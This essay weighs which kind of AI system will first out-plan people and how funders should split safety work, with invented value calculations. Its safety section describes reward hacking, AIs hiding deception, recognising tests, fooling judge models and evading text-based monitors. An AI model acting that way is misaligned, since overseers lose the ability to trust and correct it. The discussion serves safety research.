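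Byrnes doubts that notes are enough. He imagines intelligent adults from before the invention of linear algebra trying to invent it in a relay, each working for one hour and leaving notes for the next. He expects them to fail because an hour is far too short to become comfortable with matrices, let alone invent the next concept. The comparison is a little unfair to language models, which can read a book in seconds. But reading about an idea is different from being able to build on it, and Byrnes thinks language models can build well only on ideas they absorbed during training.

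He also denies that a model could learn the skill by imitating people who have it. If a language model read the diaries of 1,000 people who each spent a month studying a branch of mathematics, Byrnes expects it would learn the mathematics and the usual misunderstandings, but not the process by which the students improved. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (March 2026), he argues that if a language model did keep learning, the ability would come from the program that updates its parameters. That may be true, but AI companies can write such programs, so it isn't much of an obstacle.

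### What Byrnes concedes about coding agents

In an interview in early 2026, a software engineer told Byrnes that he had almost stopped reading his own code because an AI agent could change it faster than he could. The engineer paid $200 a month for the agent and would have paid $20,000. Byrnes hadn't tried the agents himself but believed the reports. He had never made a firm prediction about them, but said that if forced to guess, he would have expected them to be less capable.

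Byrnes has also stopped saying that language models will "plateau", since they clearly keep improving. He now claims that they will never match people at certain things, above all building new concepts on top of other new concepts. He accepts that agents can write nearly all the software people want from day to day, because it is similar enough to existing code. He was unsure whether the remaining gaps would soon close, or whether an AI could take over the world without the missing ability.

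Some of his examples are testable. He guesses that if he spent a year inventing a strange programming language and kept it off the internet, an agent would be worse at using it than he would be. He also expects a language model to do badly if it has a month to learn to control an oddly shaped robot without reinforcement learning. Language models have since become better at controlling robots, though they still fail at precise movements.

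Byrnes attributes language models' success at maths olympiads to the tens of thousands of published problems and the limited number of techniques needed to solve them. This explanation is much less convincing for the Riemann hypothesis, which Williams reports that Levent Alpöge proved with Claude in November 2026. But Byrnes had allowed that a language model might reach a new concept if existing knowledge brought it close enough. He doubts that the model could then work with the concept for months and build a new field on it. One proof doesn't test this, particularly as Alpöge says he chose the direction of the search.

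### Can a model learn from its own output?

A reader of the interview suggested getting around the problem by having a million copies of one model each collect a week of experience, then training the next model on the results. The series of models would learn continually even though no single model did, much as human knowledge grows although each person dies.

Byrnes replied that training a model on its own words doesn't make it smarter. Suppose a model answers a question with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. If it trains on a large, unfiltered sample of its own answers, its probabilities stay the same, because 60% of the sample is A. If the sampling method favours the likelier answer, the model becomes more confident without learning anything. For example, if each round squares the odds, A's share rises from 60% to 69%, then 84%, then 96%, even if A is wrong.

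A better method would be to let the model think for a long time and train only on its conclusions. Byrnes thinks this might work for a while, until mistakes accumulate. If 2% of the stored conclusions are wrong and each new one depends on ten old ones, about 18% of the new conclusions will depend on at least one mistake. The next round would be worse, and he expects the models to get "dumber and dumber".

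Other readers answered that nobody would train on unchecked output. They said agents could run experiments, ask people to review the results and keep only the output that passed. A commenter on Byrnes's post added that a later model might be clever enough to notice its predecessors' mistakes, so each generation would be more reliable than the last.

Much therefore depends on how well anyone can check the conclusions. In mathematics and software, a program can check them, so the readers are probably right about those fields. Byrnes points out that people developed mathematics for centuries without proof-checking software. But they had colleagues who looked for errors, whereas copies of a model tend to miss the same errors. In fields such as business strategy or the design of institutions, where a good test may take years, nobody has shown that a series of models can keep improving on its own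 conclusions.

### The era of experience

David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo and MuZero, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, make a forecast similar to Byrnes's but are much more hopeful about it. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that learning from human data is approaching its limits and that the next large gains will come from agents that learn from their own actions over months or years.

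One of their examples is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. Outside mathematics, they want rewards to come from measurable effects in the world. A health assistant, for instance, could learn from its user's heart rate, sleep and step count, and the user's feedback would adjust the weight of each.

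Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which pursues this approach. Hafner's company, Embo, applies related ideas to robots. Neither company has shown a system that plans across many kinds of work. The approach has attracted talented people, but so far it has strong results only where a computer can supply the experience the system learns from.

### Language models are absorbing reinforcement learning

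An agent can learn by trial and error only if it sometimes succeeds. One that started from random numbers and pressed random keys would never repair a company's website, so it would never receive a reward. A language model might succeed in one attempt out of eight, which is enough to learn from. Imitating human text first thus solves the problem that limited reinforcement learning to games, and the companies that build language models now use both methods. On this view, the era of experience has already begun in language models.

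Dreamer 4 provides some evidence against this view. When Hafner and colleagues trained agents purely by imitation, an agent that started from Dreamer's world model played Minecraft better than one that started from Gemma 3, although Gemma had trained on far more data. General knowledge is not always the best starting point, at least for a task that depends on quick movements, though it probably is for running a business.

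Byrnes accepts that the merger might succeed. He writes that either language models will keep relying on imitation and something else will overtake them, or someone will change them until they rely mainly on consequentialism. He expects the first outcome. Both outcomes would raise the same safety problem but imply different forecasts. If the merger succeeds, the first general superhuman planner will be a descendant of today's language-model agents, and the companies that now lead will probably build it.

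Combining language models with reinforcement learning is the better bet on present evidence, because it has already made the models much better at long tasks, while no system without a language model plans well outside a narrow domain. Byrnes replies that the lack of results means little, because parts of a brain-like design might not improve any current product, just as a heat shield is essential on a spacecraft but useless on an airliner. He may be right, but then outsiders cannot tell whether the design is two years away or thirty.

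He expects very little warning. Once the method works, he thinks it could go from obscurity to superintelligence in a year or two, or less, because a company that could build one human-level system could run a million faster copies that share what they learn.

### Safety priorities if reinforcement learners lead

Most of the work would have to go into the reward function. A reinforcement learner looks for whatever raises its reward, and Byrnes argues that this makes it ruthless by default, meaning indifferent to people's welfare except where that affects its goal. An agent rewarded for making someone happy might drug them, and one punished for lying learns not to get caught. Silver and Sutton's health assistant could raise its reward by persuading the user to strap the step counter to a dog, and if complaints lowered the reward, it would also have a reason to hide this. Byrnes reluctantly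 puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 90%, mainly because he knows of no reward function that would prevent such ruthlessness.

In Byrnes's view, people also learn by reinforcement, but most aren't ruthless because the brain's reward function includes social instincts. These instincts make people care about their friends, feel pride and want to fit in. Byrnes spent years studying how they work and is now trying to describe them in terms that an AI developer could use.

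These human instincts are promising to study because they seem to respond to thoughts as well as behaviour. Someone who finds a wallet may feel bad about keeping it even when nobody is watching. But an honest AI agent and a successful liar would get the same reward if it were based only on what an overseer can see. To copy the instincts, engineers would need to base part of the reward on the agent's internal activity and stop the agent from learning to disguise that activity.

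Byrnes doesn't have a finished design, and he admits that the human example doesn't prove that one exists. Kindness might also require a human body and a childhood among other people. He notes that some human sociopaths are highly capable, so developers could probably build a very intelligent system without solving this problem.

Commenters on Byrnes's post raised several objections. One was that Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, never tried to bribe the judges, because it couldn't consider anything beyond the board. Byrnes agrees that narrow systems can be safe. But he expects people to build systems that run companies, which would have to consider everything, including judges and bribes.

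Another commenter argues that people became trustworthy because others avoided those who weren't, and that developers could select AIs in the same way, with the added advantage that they can inspect a network and test it in thousands of invented situations. Byrnes answers that a capable AI would recognise the tests and behave well in them. If developers trained against signs of deception, the AI might learn to hide them. He also points out that evolution selected the brain's reward function itself, whereas AI developers normally write theirs by hand. They could search for reward functions automatically, but the search would favour agents that looked trustworthy on whatever the developers could measure.

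A third objection came from someone who thought it more than 50% likely that regular training in good character would keep a learning system decent, as it does for language models now. Byrnes thinks this training works on language models because they have learned from human writing what honest people do. The further continual learning takes a model from that starting point, the less the word "honest" will guide its behavior. Developers could use a fixed copy of an older model as a judge, but a much more capable system would learn to fool it.

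Byrnes makes a good case that decency won't appear by itself in a powerful reinforcement learner. He hasn't shown that the available methods would fail, since nobody has tried them on such a system. Developers could partly test this with language models by training versions of one model with increasing amounts of reinforcement learning and giving each the same chances to cheat, lie or evade monitoring. If behaviour got steadily worse despite character training, that would support Byrnes, and developers would find out while the systems were still fairly weak.

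World models that people can read would also help. A reader suggested running an agent's world model forward to see where its plans lead, and discarding the agent if they led to harm. Byrnes replied that a brain-like model might contain ten million unlabelled concepts with a billion connections between them, and might change five times a second. No team could keep up with that by hand. MuZero already has a small version of this problem, because its hidden states don't have to correspond to anything a person would recognise. Dreamer's developers can turn its predictions back into pictures, and a design that allows this would be worth choosing even if it played slightly worse.

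Safety tests go out of date when a system keeps learning after release. A robot that was gentle when tested might later learn that people move out of its way if it pushes them. Developers could let one copy learn separately, test it after a fixed amount of new experience, and only then update the others. They would also need to keep earlier versions so they could undo a change that turned out badly.

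## How to divide safety work when the first system is unknown

Each kind of system needs some safety work of its own, and much of that work would take years. So funders and laboratories have to decide what to start before anyone knows which kind will first plan better than people. Expert surveys are an obvious source of estimates, but few have included a direct question about this.

### What experts expect to work

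The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) ran the best-known recent survey alongside a panel report on the future of AI research. One question was how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, 76% of respondents answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The Decoder reports that 475 people took part, 67% of them from academia and 53% from North America.

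Respondents could skip topics, so the 76% may be based on far fewer than 475 people. For example, only 31% answered the questions on embodied AI. Of those, 75% agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research, but AAAI warns that they chose the topic themselves.

Fortune (2025) presented the 76% as support for Yann LeCun, who had said that "just scaling up LLMs" would not lead to human-level AI. But the question covered all current approaches, so people who expect robots to lead, favour LeCun's design or think neural networks need hand-written logic could all have answered "unlikely". The panel also worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when the best agents had a time horizon of less than an hour on METR's tasks. Recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a week.

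A share of respondents is also different from a probability. If the 76% each gave scaling a 20% chance of producing AGI and everyone else gave it 70%, the average estimate would be 32%.

Forecasting sites have more precise questions about architecture, but the answers hardly help predict which candidate will come first. On Metaculus, the forecast for Barnett's question *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* was 95% in November 2024, with 267 forecasters. Recommenders, robots, language models, V-JEPA 2 and Dreamer all use deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers.

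In February 2026, Manifold's play-money market *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* stood at 51%. A transformer is the type of network behind GPT, in which each part of the input can draw directly on the others. V-JEPA 2 and most vision-language-action models are transformers too, so a "yes" would not mean that a language model had come first. The market also seems to have had few traders.

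An older survey suggests that experts are not very good at picking the winning approach. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports on a questionnaire that 170 of 549 invited people answered in 2012 and 2013. They chose from a list the approaches that might contribute most to machines able to do most jobs as well as a typical person, and could choose more than one.

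| Approach | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% |
| Large-scale datasets | 35.5% |
| Embodied systems | 34.9% |
| A method nobody yet knows | 32.5% |
| Robotics | 4.1% |

Neural networks trained on large datasets have since produced all the leading systems, yet "neural networks" and "large datasets" each got less than 40% in the survey, and "cognitive science" came first. The wording of the options mattered greatly, since a robot is an embodied system but "robotics" got about an eighth as many votes as "embodied systems". The choice of experts also mattered, since 46% of those from a conference on AGI chose whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software), but none of the most-cited researchers did.

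### What they expect about timing

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that a panel gave between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year that would probably happen if it did. It defined AGI as a commercial system that does at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a 90th-percentile professional, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

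The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

These dates may be too late. The panel's median expert also forecast that the longest task AI would complete with 80% reliability on METR's benchmark by the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos. In an earlier round, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, in November 2026, as Williams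 reported. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) found that every forecaster it followed who changed their estimate between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

The form of the question could also make the predicted dates later. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that, in an earlier round, predicting how panellists would vote was different from predicting the event itself. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 might expect the panel to argue about it until 2045, and would then answer 2045.

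Answers about AGI are only a rough guide to world modelling and planning. The institute's definition requires skill in every office job, but a system could plan a supply chain better than the best people and still write bad legal contracts. Such a system could arrive long before AGI. The definition also leaves out physical work, so answers based on it don't show when robots will handle objects well. The AAAI question was about whether current methods will be enough, not which kind of system will reach AGI first. A respondent could think that language models will never become AGI and still expect them to be the first to plan better than people at most office work.

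### From a forecast to priorities

Probability alone doesn't determine priorities. The value of a safety project for one kind of system can be written as

$$V = p \times H \times r \times q.$$

Here p is the chance that this kind of system comes first, H is the harm if nobody is ready, r is the share of that harm the project would prevent if finished in time, and q is the chance that it finishes in time. A longer lead time lowers q. Vendrov and Nixon's estimate for recommenders was a simpler multiplication of this type.

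Suppose a funder can pay for one more team. All the numbers below are invented, and harm is on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Language-model agents | Robots | Brain-like learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of coming first (p) | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Harm if nobody is ready (H) | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| Share of harm the team prevents (r) | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| Time the work takes | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years |
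| Chance of finishing in time (q) | 50% | 90% | 40% |
| **Value (V)** | **1.50** | **0.72** | **1.20** |

The team prevents a smaller share of the harm from language-model agents because many others already work on them. The estimated harm from robots is lower because a company can't copy a robot in seconds. Agents still rank first, but small changes to the estimates reverse the order.

| Change | Agents | Robots | Brain-like learners |
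|---|---|---|---|
| None | **1.50** | 0.72 | 1.20 |
| Agents' chance falls to 50%, brain-like learners' rises to 40% | 1.25 | 0.72 | **1.60** |
| Work on agents takes 4 years, with a 20% chance of finishing in time | 0.60 | 0.72 | **1.20** |

In the second row, the most valuable kind of work changes when the chance that agents come first falls below about 55%. No survey is nearly precise enough to distinguish 55% from 60%. With the longer lead time, work on agents becomes the least valuable of the three, although agents are still the most likely to come first.

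The best way to place several teams depends on how quickly returns diminish. If each extra team on the same kind of system adds half as much as the one before, the best split of four teams is two on agents, one on brain-like learners and one on robots, for a total of 1.50 + 0.75 + 1.20 + 0.72 = 4.17. Putting all four on agents would achieve only 2.81. But if every team on agents added the full 1.50, all four together would achieve 6.00, and the funder should put all four there. Returns can also increase at first, since one person with a borrowed robot may learn almost nothing while five people with a proper test room learn a lot.

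The calculation is a simplification because it counts only the system that comes first. A robot that arrives three years after the first superhuman agent can still hurt people. But if the agent is trustworthy, it could do much of the safety research on the robot, which is a reason to give the first system some extra weight.

### When the kinds merge

A single language model may run inside all three kinds of system, although the table presents them as rivals. Gemini already supplies part of YouTube's recommender and writes answers in Google Search, and language models can supervise robots. The question may then become which part of a system does the planning, rather than which kind of system comes first.

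Under Manifold's rules, if the first AGI combines several models, the market resolves according to the one responsible for most of the reasoning and planning. The rule is sensible, but that model can be hard to identify. For example, a language model might suggest 50 videos and a separate ranker might pick the one most likely to bring the viewer back next month. The ranker selects for a longer-term result, though the language model may contain far more knowledge about the world.

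Testers could find out which part of a system does the planning by replacing one part at a time with an older version. If an older language model makes a household robot start washing the sheets after the guests have arrived, the language model was doing the planning. If an older controller makes the robot drop the sheets but still do everything in the right order, the controller was only carrying out the plan.

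A better frontier model doesn't usually produce a better robot. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) explains that robotics companies mostly use small vision-language models, which are already good enough at recognising objects and understanding commands. Once frontier models are capable enough, though, they might control robots themselves or greatly improve how robot models are trained. Robots could then improve much faster than their own scaling laws predict. GPT-6 Astra's recent results with robotic arms suggest that this may have begun.

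Merging language models with other systems makes safety work on the models more valuable, because one improvement could protect people who use a search engine, a feed or a robot, but one fault could also appear in all three. It also leaves unclear who is responsible when separate groups build a system's components, a question AAAI raises. The developer of a language model may test it in conversation, and a robot maker may test the robot's arm for excessive force. Neither test would show whether the combination obeys an instruction to put an aerosol can on a hot stove. Someone has to be responsible for testing that, and the company that sells the finished product is the natural choice, provided that the model's developer gives it enough access.

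### Which safety work carries over

AAAI also asks how far one method, such as a general alignment technique, can solve many safety problems, and whether this depends on how general-purpose the technology is. A useful test for a project is how much of it would still apply if a different kind of system came first. The table orders the work roughly by how well it carries over, from best to worst.

| Safety work | What would carry over | What people would have to redo |
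|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Trained staff, access agreements and the right to publish | Most of the tests |
| Security and permissions | Protection against theft; limits on money, accounts and computers | Limits on new kinds of action, such as physical force |
| Checks on rewards | Methods of searching for ways to cheat | The repair for each reward function |
| Interpretability | Methods of reading and editing a network's internal activity | The catalogue of what that activity means |
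| Monitoring | Human approval for actions that nobody can undo | Anything that relies on written reasoning |
| Training in good character | Ways to test whether it worked | The training itself, if the system didn't learn from human writing |
| Audits of feeds | Randomised experiments on users | Measures of what people watch and click |
| Physical testing | Methods of staging rare accidents | Test rooms, dummies and limits on force |

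Institutions carry over best from one kind of AI system to another because they don't depend on how a system works inside. For this reason, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends expertise, evaluation capacity and ways of tracking trends, which it contrasts with "bets on specific technical architectures". Language models drafted most of this RAND report, and RAND researchers checked it.

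Interpretability is in the middle of the table because researchers have already used probes on language models and on networks that play Othello or predict orbits. But years spent identifying the concepts in one language model would help little with a system that has different concepts and keeps changing them. Monitoring is more fragile than it looks because it currently benefits from agents reasoning in words. A system that planned with hidden states, as MuZero does, would produce no text for a monitor to read.

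Work that carries over gains value from every kind of system it helps with. In the invented example, suppose an evaluation team could prevent only 3% of the harm from each kind, less than any of the specialised teams. It needs one year, so it has an 80% chance of being ready for agents and is almost certain to be ready for the other two. Its value is then

$$(0.6 \times 100 \times 0.03 \times 0.8) + (0.1 \times 40 \times 0.03) + (0.3 \times 100 \times 0.03) = 2.46,$$

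which is well above the 1.50 for specialised work on agents.

Theory could also carry over from one kind of system to another. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a research agenda on superintelligence, calls for a "paradigm agnostic" understanding of advanced AI and asks how much we can learn about the systems that will replace today's from the features today's lack. The theorem of Richens and colleagues is an example of such theory because it applies regardless of how developers built the agent. However, no household or office meets its assumptions.

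Researchers often claim that a method is general without trying it on more than one kind of system. They could test the claim with a small experiment. For example, they could try a method for detecting hidden goals in language models on a small Dreamer agent that someone had secretly trained to collect the wrong item.

### The case for concentrating

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that extrapolating from the scaling of language models is the best way to forecast AI, even for people who think a new paradigm is necessary. As long as scaling works, the leading laboratories have little reason to risk a different approach. If it stops working, they will try the alternatives they already know, and progress will continue from where language models left off.

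Alexander's argument is about forecasts, but it also supports concentrating safety work on the companies that build language models. They have the computing power to scale up a rival design quickly, so agreements with them on testing and security would still be useful if the architecture changed.

Concentrating on language-model agents is also practical, because researchers can run experiments on them today and find out within weeks that an idea is wrong. They can't do that with a brain-like learner, because none exists. In the worked example, the 10% reduction in harm from work on brain-like learners assumes that researchers have guessed the design correctly. If there is only a one in four chance of that, and the work is otherwise useless, its value falls from 1.20 to 0.30, below even the value of work on robots. Rohin Shah's advice to do whatever helps most with aligning AGI also supports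 this focus, now that the leading candidate is available to study.

Sarma and colleagues describe a risk in arguing for insurance against every possibility. Almost any precaution looks worthwhile when compared with a large enough catastrophe, but money spent on speculative cases can't go to present problems. Their warning is about preparing for early AGI, but it applies equally to unlikely architectures, because someone can always think of another design that might come first.

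### The case for spreading some effort

Steven Byrnes is the clearest advocate of working on a less likely candidate. He expects brain-like AGI to arrive with very little warning, so safety work that takes five years would have to start long before the design appears. This argument holds even if brain-like AGI isn't the most likely outcome, as long as its chance is more than negligible and early work would help.

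Alexander's own figures give some support to this side. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years will probably last about as long again. In its usual form, the chance that it lasts more than another t years is

$$\frac{T}{T+t}.$$

One crude rule estimates when the next breakthrough will come using only the age of the last one. Transformers appeared nine years ago, so the rule gives a 50% chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. Modern deep learning is about 16 years old, which gives a 25% chance of something that important within about five years. The answer depends on which breakthroughs one counts, but if the rule is even roughly right, a safety programme that would be useless after a change of architecture has a substantial chance of becoming obsolete before it finishes.

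Sarma and colleagues look for strategies that do reasonably well in many possible futures, rather than the best strategy for one future. By supporting a small team now, a funder can inexpensively keep the option of expanding work on one kind of system later. For example, two people who spend three years learning how reward functions shape a reinforcement learner could train twenty others if the evidence began to favor that kind of system. A funder without such a team would first have to find someone to teach them.

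This only works if the funder notices when the evidence changes. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching whether the next, much larger models do well on unfamiliar problems, questions of cause and effect, and long tasks. Steady improvement would favour language models, and a plateau despite far more computing power would favour the alternatives. They also advise against thresholds that automatically trigger a response, since AI has already passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable without much change in policy. A funder could instead write down its probabilities and lead times and recalculate every six months. Unlike a crash-test facility, which has only one use, an interpretability researcher can switch from a language model to a robot model within months, so the funder could also hire with such a switch in mind.
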